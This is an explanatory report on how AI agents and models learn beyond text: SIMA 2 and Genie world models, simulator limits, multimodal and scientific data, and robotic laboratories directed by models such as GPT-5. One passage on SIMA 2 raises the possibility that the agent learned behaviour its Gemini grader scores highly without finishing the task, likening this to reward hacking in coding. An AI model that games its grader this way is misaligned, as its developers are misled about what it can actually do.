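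The team also tested SIMA 2 in games it had not trained on. In Minecraft, it succeeded at least once at 26 of 50 kinds of task, while SIMA 1 managed two. People who had never played Minecraft succeeded at 19% of a smaller set of tasks on their first attempts, and first-time players of ASKA, a Viking survival game, succeeded at 32%. The researchers warn against comparing these figures closely with the agent's. People often ran out of time, while the agent tended to fail because it explored poorly. People also learned the game within two or three tasks, after which they no longer counted as beginners.

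To let SIMA 2 learn an unfamiliar game by itself, the researchers added two more Gemini models. One looked at the game and set a task that seemed achievable. The other scored a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as a success. SIMA 2 then trained on its own scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks in ASKA, it went from succeeding at less than a quarter to succeeding at all of them. Its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for several hours.

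A Gemini model supplied both the training reward and the final scores, which weakens this result. Some of the improvement could come from learning behavior that the model scores highly even when it doesn't complete the task, as with the reward hacking that developers see in coding tasks. Progress through the game is harder to fake, and the self-trained agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 when the researchers guided the agents through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings. It built a shelter within an hour.

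The researchers then repeated the method in worlds generated by Genie 3. SIMA 2 practised in urban scenes, where a task might be to find a lollipop in a sweet shop, and then took tests in natural ones, where it might have to walk to a red mushroom. Its scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones, so the gain carried over to a different kind of scene. But the tasks mainly involved finding the way to something, and a Gemini model again graded the results. Genie 3 could hardly have supported more complicated tasks, since according to Hafner and colleagues it offers only camera movements and one all-purpose "interact" button.

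Other results in the paper are demonstrations. Before any of this extra training, SIMA 2 could walk to landmarks in photorealistic Genie 3 worlds. With a person giving instructions, it also got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, a game it had never seen. These runs show that the agent can do these tasks at least once, but there is no success rate or comparison to show how reliably it does them or whether an environment improved the agent.

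### Genie 4 and the problem of drift

DeepMind unveiled Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. Users can change the weather or add a person by typing while the simulation runs, and the model generates matching sound and speech. It keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model that can simulate humans, physics, and sound?*.

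Google DeepMind's model page, *Genie 4*, says the model supports "a few minutes" of continuous interaction. It acknowledges that objects and visual details can drift, more noticeably in longer runs, after several complex edits, or when the user moves around the scene. Published limits for Genie 3 also vary. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds* reports several minutes before visible errors appear, while TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* says the model retains up to a minute of its own output. The one-minute figure probably describes how long a place stays the same while the user is away, and the longer figures how long the simulation can keep running.

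A small error rate is enough to cause these limits. Suppose each frame has a 0.1% chance of breaking the scene's consistency, for example by moving a door. At 24 frames a second, a minute has 1,440 frames, and the chance of no break is 0.999^1440, or about 24%. Over two minutes it is about 6%. For half of all one-hour runs to stay consistent, the chance of a break would have to be no more than about 1 in 125,000 per frame.

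This calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent, but in practice one error makes later ones more likely. If the model puts the door in the wrong place, that frame becomes part of the history from which it predicts the next one. LeCun's argument about language models continuing from their own mistakes applies here too. Dreamer 4 limits this effect by adding a little noise to the frames it has already generated, which makes it less sensitive to small flaws in them.

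The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* points out that two minutes is short for a long training run, but an agent can practise a long task in parts. Dreamer 4 learned the steps of a 20-minute task in a model with a memory of under ten seconds, because each practice run started from a recorded moment and most steps quickly led to something visible. Short runs are much less useful when a choice has a delayed effect, since an agent that leaves a tap running in a two-minute world won't see the flood.

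Genie 4 also comes with a robotics demonstration, in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon model wrote a step-by-step plan for a task and sent the steps to Genie 4 as captions while the simulation ran. By contrast, Google said that Genie 3, when used with the SIMA agent, had no information about the agent's goal and simulated only the results of the agent's actions. A simulator that receives a caption such as "the gripper lifts the cup" may show the cup rising even if the robot's grip would have failed. Google DeepMind reports no success rate for a robot in this experiment and lists training agents such as SIMA among the model's future applications, so at launch Genie 4 was evidence of better simulation but not yet of better agents.

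### What a simulator can't contain

A learned simulator holds only what its data and design imply. Hafner and colleagues trained a model only on video of Minecraft's ordinary landscape, and it predicted badly when started from an image of the Nether, an underworld of lava and red rock. When they added video from the Nether and another unusual region, but still no record of the players' actions there, the model achieved about 80% of the benefit that including those actions would have brought. It could apply the controls it had already learned to a new place, but only after training on video of that place. Similarly, a model trained without data on a new alloy under stress can generate a video of the alloy bending or snapping, but the video would be a guess.

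Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis gives a more general reason to expect such gaps. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023) summarises it as the claim that, for many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best way to behave. More computing power may not close the gap between agent and world. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that it also lets sensors capture the world in finer detail, which gives the agent more to model. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* argues that an agent of any size faces such a constraint because it is part of the world it is trying to model.

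If the hypothesis is right, an agent can't finish learning in a simulator before it is deployed. It has to use approximations and keep correcting them as it encounters new parts of the world. This is the basis of Sutton's 2026 objection to synthetic data. He called any simulation of the physical world microscopic and said, "There's no way we can have synthetic data for other people's minds," according to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data is 'a big mistake'*.

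Taken literally, the remark about minds goes too far. Language models predict much of what people say, and a simulated customer built from thousands of real complaints could give an agent useful practice. But Sutton is right that a simulation can't reveal what a particular customer wants if nothing in the records indicates it. DeepMind also lists accurately simulating several independent agents in a shared world as an unsolved problem for Genie 4.

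The size of the world matters less if a simulator only has to get right what a task depends on. Simulating the robot pushing a box requires roughly correct friction and weight, but not the grain of the table or the history of the room. Dreamer 4's model retained nothing for longer than ten seconds and made errors in the inventory, yet practising in it nearly doubled the agent's success with iron pickaxes in the real game. Even the hypothesis's supporters rely on simplified worlds for research. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar et al., 2024) proposes two criteria for simulators that would reproduce the difficulty of a world larger than the agent at a scale small enough for quick experiments.

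An agent can also become more skilled through practice without learning new facts. Dreamer 4 improved in the last stage of its training without seeing new recordings, just as AlphaGo Zero improved from only the rules of Go. If a simulator has the right equations for air flow, an agent could use it to find a wing shape that no engineer has thought of.

Some researchers expect learned simulators to become much more complete. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which holds that as models improve, their internal representations converge on a shared picture of reality. If so, the worlds that a model like Genie generates might converge on the process that produces the real one, and an agent trained in them could transfer to the real world without further learning. The evidence so far is much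 more limited. Dreamer 4 transferred from a model of one game to the game itself, and SIMA 2 transferred from some generated worlds to others.

Developers often don't know in advance which details matter, which also weakens the argument that a simulator only has to get those details right. They can leave the grain of the table out of a box-pushing simulator because people understand how boxes slide. For a new drug or an unfamiliar machine, nobody may have thought to record the detail that decides the outcome, and an agent could practise for years in a simulator without it and only get better at the wrong task. Developers would discover the omission by trying the agent's solution in reality and comparing the result with the prediction. They could then use the difference to correct the simulator, which is close to what Javed wants agents to do for themselves.

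## Images, video and scientific measurements as training data

Photographs, videos and the readings of scientific instruments already record some of what text and simulators leave out. Adding this material to a model's training could supply more tokens when text runs short, provide information that nobody has written down, such as how a wet rope slips through a hand, and improve the model's reasoning on questions that involve no picture. Each effect needs separate evidence, because a billion new photographs might teach a model a great deal about what things look like without teaching it anything about how to plan.

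### How many tokens a picture is worth

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. The video estimate comes mostly from YouTube, which had about 14 billion videos averaging just over ten minutes each. The image estimate assumes that people take about a trillion pictures a year.

To compare this stock with text, the researchers converted images and video into text tokens. Some efficient encoders turn an image into only 32 tokens, but these come from a smaller vocabulary than text tokens, so each carries less information. The researchers therefore counted an image as 22 text tokens and used the same figure for a second of video. At that rate, twenty trillion items make 440 trillion tokens, which they rounded to 400 trillion. They estimated that the indexed web holds 500 trillion tokens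 of text, so images and video would nearly double the stock of training data. If demand kept growing 2.4-fold a year, a doubled stock would last about ten months longer.

The number of tokens to count for each image or second of video is very uncertain. Epoch's range is 2 to 290, which gives a total of 40 trillion to 5.8 quadrillion tokens. Meta's Chameleon model used 1,024 tokens per image, and at that rate the same material would come to 20 quadrillion. But dividing an image into more tokens doesn't make it more instructive, so the token count is a poor guide to how much a model could learn from the material.

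In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gave a higher figure, suggesting that multimodal data might increase the public stock of training data tenfold or more, enough to cover about two and a half years of growth in demand. The extra data would help only if training on pictures improved valuable abilities as much as training on text does, and Epoch was unsure that it would. Models still did worse than people on questions about pictures, even at a level of difficulty the models had already mastered in text.

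### LeCun's comparison with a child

Yann LeCun argues that text contains too little information to teach a model how the world works. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he estimated that a large language model trains on about 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. A person would need 170,000 years to read that much. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second, for a total of about 10^15 bytes. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, calculates the 20 megabytes from two eyes, with a million nerve fibres in each and 10 bytes a second per fibre.

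On these figures, the child has received over 50 times as much data as the model. LeCun gave new figures at a conference in Paris in 2026, putting the text on the internet and a four-year-old's visual experience at about 10^14 bytes each, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. Over 16,000 hours, 10^14 bytes is just under 2 megabytes a second, about a tenth of his earlier rate. The lower rate is closer to that in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, where Koch and colleagues (2006) estimated that a human retina transmits about 10 million bits a second, or 2.5 megabytes a second for two eyes.

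| Assumptions | Child's vision by age four | Model's text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MB a second; 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes | 1.2 × 10^15 bytes | 2 × 10^13 bytes | 58 |
| 2 MB a second; the same text | 1.2 × 10^14 bytes | 2 × 10^13 bytes | 6 |
| 2 MB a second; Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens at 4 bytes | 1.2 × 10^14 bytes | 1.4 × 10^14 bytes | 0.8 |

Alibaba's Qwen3 has therefore trained on slightly more bytes than a four-year-old has seen. LeCun can reply that no language model has learned to clear a dinner table, which a ten-year-old learns immediately. But if similar amounts of data lead to such different skills, the amount can't explain the difference. The child must have data better suited to the task or a better way of learning from it.

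Bytes are a poor measure, since two estimates for a second of visual input differ by a factor of more than 20,000. Epoch counts a second of video as 22 tokens, or 88 bytes at the rate in the last row of the table, while LeCun counts a second of sight as 2 million bytes.

The difference arises because most of what reaches the eye repeats what was there a moment before. LeCun accepts that video is redundant, but he says this redundancy makes it useful for self-supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict hidden parts of the data from the rest. When a ball rolls behind a sofa, a model can learn to predict where it will come out only because the earlier frames carry information about the later ones. Static has no redundancy, so a model can learn nothing from it. LeCun's argument is sound but incomplete, because an hour of video of a parked car is also highly redundant and teaches almost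 nothing after the first few seconds.

### What people born blind know

People blind from birth reason, plan and learn as well as anyone else, though they have received none of LeCun's 10^14 bytes of visual data, so general intelligence doesn't depend on vision, at least in people. They also know a good deal about how things look.

LeCun's position can accommodate this. He told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, possibly a simulated one, because an environment is much richer than anything language can express. A blind child handles objects, hears them fall and learns the layout of a room by walking around it, while a model trained only on text has no such experience. The example of blindness therefore weakens the argument from visual bandwidth more than it weakens the case for experience of some kind.

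Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) argue in *How important is language for human-like intelligence* that language contributes more to general intelligence than LeCun allows. Words are abstractions that earlier generations worked out, and learning them is much easier than reinventing them. For example, few people could invent number words, and people without them struggle to keep track of exact quantities. A model that learns to predict text acquires thousands of these abstractions without having to invent them.

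Lupyan and colleagues also point to deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language. These children can see, but they have difficulty with spatial reasoning and with working out what other people believe. If vision alone taught general reasoning, they should have less trouble. They also miss much of ordinary teaching and company, which may explain some of their difficulty. Still, the comparison suggests that growing up without language reduces general ability more than growing up without sight does.

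Text still leaves things out. Tan and Jaiswal (*The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, 2023) point out that a description is one person's interpretation of a scene. The caption "a person smiling" suggests happiness, which the writer has guessed, and omits the exact shape of the mouth. A fuller description soon becomes too long to be practical and is still incomplete. A photograph keeps details that the writer didn't think worth mentioning, and some of them may matter for a later question.

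### Learning to plan from video

LeCun left Meta and founded a company, AMI, to build world models. Brown University (2026) reports his view that these models will have to learn from images, video, audio and scientific data, most of which language model developers tend to ignore. He doesn't think they should learn by generating video. When a camera pans across a room, no model can predict what painting will come into view or the exact texture of the carpet, and he says training a model to predict such details has mostly failed to teach it anything useful. Genie 3 and Dreamer 4, which generate video that an agent can act in, suggest that he was too pessimistic about this kind of prediction, though they don't show that it is the most efficient way to learn.

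His alternative is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder network turns a video into lists of numbers that describe it. During training, part of the video is hidden, and a second network predicts the encoder's numbers for that part instead of its pixels. The encoder can then leave out the carpet's texture and keep the table's position. But it could also make prediction trivial by producing the same numbers for every video. Designers have to prevent this, for example by taking the target numbers from a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

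Assran and colleagues at Meta tested the approach in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings and the arm's movements. This network learned to predict how an action would change the encoder's description of the scene.

To use it, the researchers give the robot a picture of the goal, such as a cup in a new place. The program tries out many possible actions, a, inside the model and scores each one by

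E(a) = |P(z, a) − z_goal|

Here z is the encoder's description of the present scene, P(z, a) is the predicted description after the action, and z_goal is the description of the goal picture. The program adds up the differences, chooses the action with the lowest total, carries it out, observes the result and plans again.

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. It reached the given position in every attempt. It picked up a cup and moved it to the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, an earlier model that learned by imitating robot operators, succeeded in 15% of attempts with the cup and 10% with the box. For the cup and box tasks, the researchers also supplied pictures of the intermediate steps, so a person had already done part of the planning. There were only about ten attempts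 per task in each laboratory. The comparison also doesn't show how much the internet video contributed, because Octo differs from V-JEPA 2 in design as well as in data.

The result supports the claim that video contains information useful for physical tasks, since V-JEPA 2 needed only a few days of robot recordings to use it. It also complicates the comparison with a child. A million hours of video is about 60 times a four-year-old's waking life, yet a four-year-old handles a cup far better. If the difference were mainly due to the quantity of data, V-JEPA 2 should have done better than the child.

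### Whether pictures improve reasoning about text

Researchers began by asking whether different kinds of data help or hinder each other. Aghajanyan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran more than 250 training experiments with seven kinds of data, including text, images, speech, code and descriptions of molecules. For a mixture of two kinds, they fitted

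L(mixture) = (L₁ + L₂)/2 − C + A/N^a + B/D^b

L₁ and L₂ are the losses the model would reach on each kind of data alone, and C is the most that the two kinds can help each other. The last two terms represent competition for the model's capacity, and they shrink with more parameters, N, and more tokens, D. Two kinds of data can therefore interfere with each other in a small model but help each other in a large one. A model of speech and text with 30 billion parameters did clearly better at prediction than models trained on speech or text alone, though this doesn't show that it reasoned better.

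Many developers attach a separately trained vision system to a finished language model. A native multimodal model instead learns from pictures and text together from the start. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor and colleagues, 2025) compares two native designs, using 457 trained models. One design has a separate network for processing images, and the other feeds pieces of the image straight into the same network as the text. The second design did just as well, and better at small sizes. Because all the models learned from scratch, the comparison doesn't show whether native training beats attaching a vision system afterward.

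Training on images uses computing power that could have gone to text. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from a team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent, estimates that with one multimodal token for every ten text tokens, matching the text loss of a text-only model takes about 5% more total computing power. With three for every ten, it takes about 17% more. When the models were trained on equal amounts of text, adding multimodal data hardly changed their average scores on written tests.

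The same team then ran a better-controlled experiment in *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Web pictures usually come with captions and other text, so a model that improves after training on them may have learned from the words. The team therefore trained pairs of models on identical text in the same order, including the text around the pictures. One model in each pair received the pictures, while the other received blank placeholders of the same length. They repeated this at six model sizes, up to one that uses 3 billion parameters per token, with 250 billion tokens of pure text and 75 billion of pictures and accompanying text.

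On pure text, the difference in loss between the two versions averaged 0.006% and never exceeded 0.13% in either direction. Their average scores on 15 language tests were also nearly the same. For the text that accompanied pictures, the blanks raised the loss by about 3% with the least computing power and 8% with the most. This is expected, because a model trained only on text has no way to learn what is in a particular photograph.

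The two versions differed more on spatial problems posed entirely in words. The table gives scores for the largest pair.

| Written test | Trained with pictures | Trained with blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning, average of six kinds of task | 44.3% | 39.9% |
| Planning how to rearrange blocks | 27.6% | 21.0% |
| Building towers, problems with 5 to 12 blocks | 16.6% | 13.0% |

These tests contained no pictures, so the model trained with pictures had learned something it could apply to text. Its advantage was most consistent on tasks that require tracking where things are, such as following a route or planning a sequence of moves. On geometry and everyday physics, the advantage appeared and disappeared during training.

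This is the best evidence that visual data can improve reasoning on tasks that don't involve pictures, but the effect is modest. Adding pictures raised the largest model's score by 4.4 points, while going from the smallest model to the largest raised the score of the models trained with blanks from 15% to 40%, more than five times as much. Chance may also account for part of the 4.4 points, because the researchers trained only one pair of models at each size and the advantage varied. It was 3.6 points for the second-smallest pair, fell to about 1.2 for two larger pairs, and disappeared at one size. Qwen3's dataset is also over a hundred times as large as the one in this experiment. With that much text, a model might learn the same spatial skills without pictures, or it might make better use of the pictures.

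Transfer from text to vision seems at least as strong as the reverse. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Language Modeling* that adding visual data barely affected a model's performance on text, while adding text improved its ability to generate images. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that training on written reasoning alone improved a model's performance on visual reasoning problems but did little for visual questions about simple facts. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) found that when a model's written reasoning was already strong, reinforcement learning on visual problems mainly improved how accurately it read images. In current models, then, most reasoning ability seems to come from text, while training on images improves perception and some spatial skills.

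### Whether pictures and text teach the same thing

The platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, offers one explanation for these small effects. A representation is the list of numbers that a model computes internally for an input. Huh and colleagues expect representations to converge even between a model trained only on pictures and one trained only on text, because both kinds of data come from the same world. If so, photographs would mostly help a language model learn sooner what it would eventually have learned from enough text.

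They tested this with about a thousand pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly. They then did the same for its caption in a language model and counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared on both lists. For a picture of a lighthouse, both lists might include other lighthouses and harbours. The overlap with vision models was greater for better language models.

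Even the best pairs shared only about 16% of neighbours. This is about 16 times what chance would produce, but most of the structure still differs, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the rest is noise or real disagreement. They also accept that the argument strictly applies only where both kinds of data carry the same information. This isn't always the case, since a belief in free speech can't be photographed and a total eclipse can't be fully described in words.

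*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) found that some common measures of similarity between networks go up as the networks get larger, whether or not they have learned anything in common. After correcting for this, the researchers found that most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, although models still agreed to some extent about which items are close neighbours. A language model may therefore learn that lemons are more like limes than like bricks without learning everything that a picture of a lemon would teach it. The hypothesis gives a reason to expect diminishing returns from pictures of familiar things, but it does not show that text could replace them.

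### Measurements that nobody can read

Unlike most photographs and videos, scientific instruments record things that people can't see for themselves, so a model trained on the readings may find patterns that no human author knew. The limit on learning from human sources doesn't apply in the usual way, because the measured values come from nature, even though people built the instruments.

Protein shapes are the best-known example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had spent decades working out these shapes one at a time, often by scattering X-rays off crystals. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 known structures and from the amino-acid sequences of related proteins. Two amino acids that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein, but people can't combine thousands of such clues by eye. *Highly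 accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports that in a 2020 contest on unpublished structures, AlphaFold's typical error was about one ångström, less than the width of an atom, while the next best method's was nearly three times as large.

Trained models have also overtaken expert methods in weather forecasting. Conventional forecasts solve equations for air, heat and moisture on a supercomputer. DeepMind's GraphCast learned from 39 years of global weather records how the atmosphere tends to change over six hours, and it repeats this step to make a ten-day forecast. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) reports that GraphCast was more accurate than the leading European forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. However, the records combine observations with a conventional physical model, which fills in the places where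 nobody took a measurement, so GraphCast built on what meteorologists already understood. According to Epoch, rare events remain a weakness of such systems.

A more recent example is sleep recordings, which doctors have used for decades without seeing all the information in them. Sensors in a sleep laboratory record a patient's brain waves, heartbeat, muscle activity and breathing overnight. Specialists use the recordings mainly to identify sleep stages and diagnose sleep disorders. Thapa and colleagues (2026), in *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, trained a model called SleepFM on about 585,000 hours of these recordings from some 65,000 people. The model first learned how the signals normally go together by matching each one to the others from the same part of the night. The researchers then linked its representations to patients' later medical records.

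From a single night's sleep recording, SleepFM could estimate the risk of 130 conditions with reasonable accuracy. When pairs of patients were compared for dementia, it gave the higher risk to the one who developed the disease sooner in about 85% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It also did better than a model that had only basic facts such as age, sex and weight, so its accuracy didn't come only from estimating age, which is itself a risk factor for dementia. The recordings therefore contained information about future illness that specialists hadn't been extracting.

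Learning something about sleep that nobody knew doesn't make SleepFM more generally intelligent. It learned to connect one kind of signal with one kind of outcome, and it can't explain its estimates, suggest a treatment or do an unrelated task such as reading a wiring diagram. AlphaFold and GraphCast are limited in the same way. Each of these models depends on people to choose what to measure, collect the readings in a consistent form and define what counts as a good prediction.

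Training one large model on many kinds of measurement might give it broader abilities, but there is less useful data than the raw volume suggests. Raw genetic data takes up petabytes, but at most 0.4% of the human genome varies between individuals. Epoch estimates that biological sequences come to tens of trillions of tokens after duplicates are removed. It also expects specialist data to matter most in fields where there is no reason to expect training on other data to help. Drug companies therefore have a good reason to collect such data, but there is little reason to expect that training on protein structures will make a model better at law.

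Pairs of models like those in *More Than Seeing* could test this. Researchers would train one model on text and real instrument readings, and the other on the same text with blanks in place of the readings, then test both on unrelated subjects. In the meantime, a general model can use a narrow one as a tool, as biologists do with AlphaFold. Such a system could outperform any individual scientist without the general model having learned from the measurements, though its breadth would still come mostly from text.

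Even a perfect reading of the records may not show what causes a pattern. Disturbed sleep might contribute to dementia, or early dementia might disturb sleep, and recordings made years before a diagnosis would look similar in either case. To find out which is true, researchers would have to improve some patients' sleep and see whether fewer of them developed dementia than the others.

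## Learning from the real world and how fast it answers

Sleep recordings that fit two explanations of dementia equally well can't show which one is right, however well a model reasons about them. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows why. For two explanations, A and B, and the existing records, D,

P(A|D) / P(B|D) = [P(D|A) / P(D|B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The left side gives the odds of A against B in light of the records. The first fraction on the right compares how well A and B predict the records, and the last gives the odds before seeing them. If A and B predict the records equally well, the first fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A new experiment can change them if A and B predict different results. For example, if doctors improve some patients' sleep and get a result eight times as likely under A as under B, even odds become eight to one in favor of A.

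A simulator built on either explanation can't supply that result, so a learner that has learned all it can from records and simulations has to try things in the world. This is why Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from the consequences of a learner's actions. How fast it can learn then depends partly on how long those consequences take to appear.

### From ten seconds to three years

If each trial must wait for the previous result, a ten-second software test allows 8,640 trials a day, while a two-week laboratory experiment allows 26 a year. Twenty years of those experiments provide as many results as 87 minutes of software tests.

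| Trial | Time for one result | Trials a year, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Software test | 10 seconds | about 3.2 million |
| Protein-making reaction | 20 hours | 438 |
| Laboratory experiment | 2 weeks | 26 |
| Trial of a drug in patients | 3 years | one third |

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) makes the same contrast. In mathematics and programming, checking a candidate costs almost nothing, and systems that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved results on problems open for decades. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and each one gives only part of the answer.

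Laboratories can speed up the search by running trials in parallel. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest of 1,000 temperature settings at which a reaction works, and each trial takes two weeks. If she runs one trial at a time and halves the range with each, she needs ten trials, or 20 weeks. If she runs nine at a time, each round cuts the range to a tenth, so she needs three rounds, or six weeks. If she runs 999 at a time, she needs one round, or two weeks. Going from nine trials per round to 999 makes the search only three times as fast, and adding more can't make it any faster. Similarly, treating more patients won't reveal in a month what a drug does over ten years.

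Capacity for parallel work is growing. The review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* gives the example of a remotely operated laboratory where a customer could process 46,620 samples a year, compared with 8,880 in a traditional laboratory.

Choosing experiments well also saves time. One common rule is to pick the experiment with the highest expected improvement:

EI = E[max(y − y_best, 0)]

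Here y is the uncertain result and y_best is the best result so far. If the best yield is 50%, an experiment certain to give 51% has an expected improvement of 1 point. One equally likely to give 40% or 60% has an expected improvement of 5 points, so the program chooses the second experiment.

A simulator can help choose the search method. *Optimized Machine Learning for Autonomous Enzymatic Reaction Intensification in a Self‐Driving Lab* describes a laboratory that compared several search methods on simulated experiments before using the best one on real enzymes. That method found good conditions for several reactions in a few experiments. The conditions agreed with earlier literature, so the study shows that the method is efficient, not that it finds new chemistry. The search covered only five conditions that people had chosen. A program that varies only temperature and acidity, for example,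 can't discover that the container's material matters.

### A laboratory that GPT-5 directed

Machines chose and ran experiments long before language models could help. A robot scientist called Adam, whose discoveries researchers reported in 2009, proposed functions for certain yeast genes and tested its proposals, according to *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) reports that Adam's successor, Eve, now uses language models to propose, test and revise hypotheses about yeast.

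Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a much larger project in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and gave it the task of making cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This process makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and the extracted contents of cells, without growing living cells. The ingredients interact in ways that are hard to predict.

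GPT-5 designed plates that each held 78 recipes, with four copies of every recipe. A program rejected designs that the robots couldn't carry out. The robots mixed the ingredients, let them react for about 20 hours, and measured how much of a fluorescent test protein had formed. GPT-5 then read the results and designed the next round. Six rounds covered 29,527 recipes in six months, whereas testing them one after another would have taken 67 years. (OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives a higher total of more than 36,000.)

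The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe, and produced 27% more protein per litre. GPT-5's choices don't explain all of the improvement, because Ginkgo's staff switched to a different DNA design and improved the cell extract halfway through. They also gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the $698 recipe. That price comes from the other team's published figures, so the comparison doesn't show how their recipe would have performed with Ginkgo's improved ingredients. OpenAI acknowledges that the result covers only one protein and that the work needed human oversight.

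Preparing ingredients, processing up to 146 plates in a round and correcting the procedure probably took much of the project's time. The 20-hour reaction didn't limit the project to six rounds, because a laboratory that started a new round every day could have run about 180. In the early plates, copies of the same recipe could vary by more than 40%. Averaging four copies halves this error, but 20% is still enough to hide most small improvements. After the staff changed some of the ingredient solutions, the typical variation fell to 17%, or about 8.5% for the average of four.

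Automated laboratories have also improved enzymes. *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* describes a laboratory that took three autonomous rounds to produce an enzyme for reading DNA that made 37% fewer errors than a commercial one.

### When 384 experiments share a mistake

In October 2026, Google and Molecule.one gave an AI system the less defined task of proposing a useful new chemical reaction and making it work. The system combined Google's Gemini 4 Argon with Molecule.one's Maria platform. Within three days, it proposed removing a nitrogen atom from a molecule and joining two common building blocks of drugs.

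IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现* reports that the AI Maria planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes. Human chemists adjusted the plan, the robots started two days later, and Maria finished analyzing the data six days after that. The experiments had not removed the nitrogen atom as planned. Chemists found that two ingredients in nearly all the experiments reacted badly with each other, which neither they nor Maria had foreseen.

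Almost all of the 384 trials contained the same mistake, so they taught the team little more about the intended reaction than a few would have. One experiment without the problematic combination worked, which shows why a batch should include some trials unlike the rest. The chemists and the AI then designed a new round, in which 37 of 96 attempts succeeded, followed by a final one in which six of seven did, according to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*. The whole project took a month.

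Laboratory results can also be misinterpreted. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making new materials, became well known in 2023, but in January 2026 its researchers corrected their claims about which materials were new and which syntheses had worked. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore treats A-Lab as evidence that the parts of such a laboratory can work together, but does not treat its count of discoveries as reliable.

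### Robots and the limits of demonstration

Many robots learn by imitating a person who steers them remotely, so if no one can steer a robot through a task well, it has few successes to imitate. Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) studied three such tasks in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*. In one, a two-armed robot had to carry a plate of eight small tomatoes without spilling any.

Their system, GLIDE, uses a coding agent to write limits on the robot's movements, such as keeping both grippers at the same height while they carry the plate. A person then steers the robot through ten attempts within these limits. The agent studies the videos and movement records and rewrites the limits, and the person tries again. Finally, the robot learns to imitate the recorded attempts and works by itself, still within the limits.

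| Task | Person without limits | Person with limits written by experts | Person with GLIDE's best limits | Robot by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying tomatoes | 0% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Standing a marker upright | 10% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Pouring wine | 0% | 60% | 90% | 60% |

The robot therefore learned tasks that people could almost never demonstrate unaided. The limits also mattered after training, since the same robot succeeded in 0%, 40% and 40% of attempts without them. But each percentage comes from only ten attempts, and Song and colleagues used the same attempts they report to choose the best of three versions of the limits, so the figures for GLIDE's best limits are probably somewhat too high. The evidence that rewriting helped is uneven. Success at pouring wine rose from 0% in the first two rounds to 90% in the third, but the robot succeeded only one more time with the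 tomatoes.

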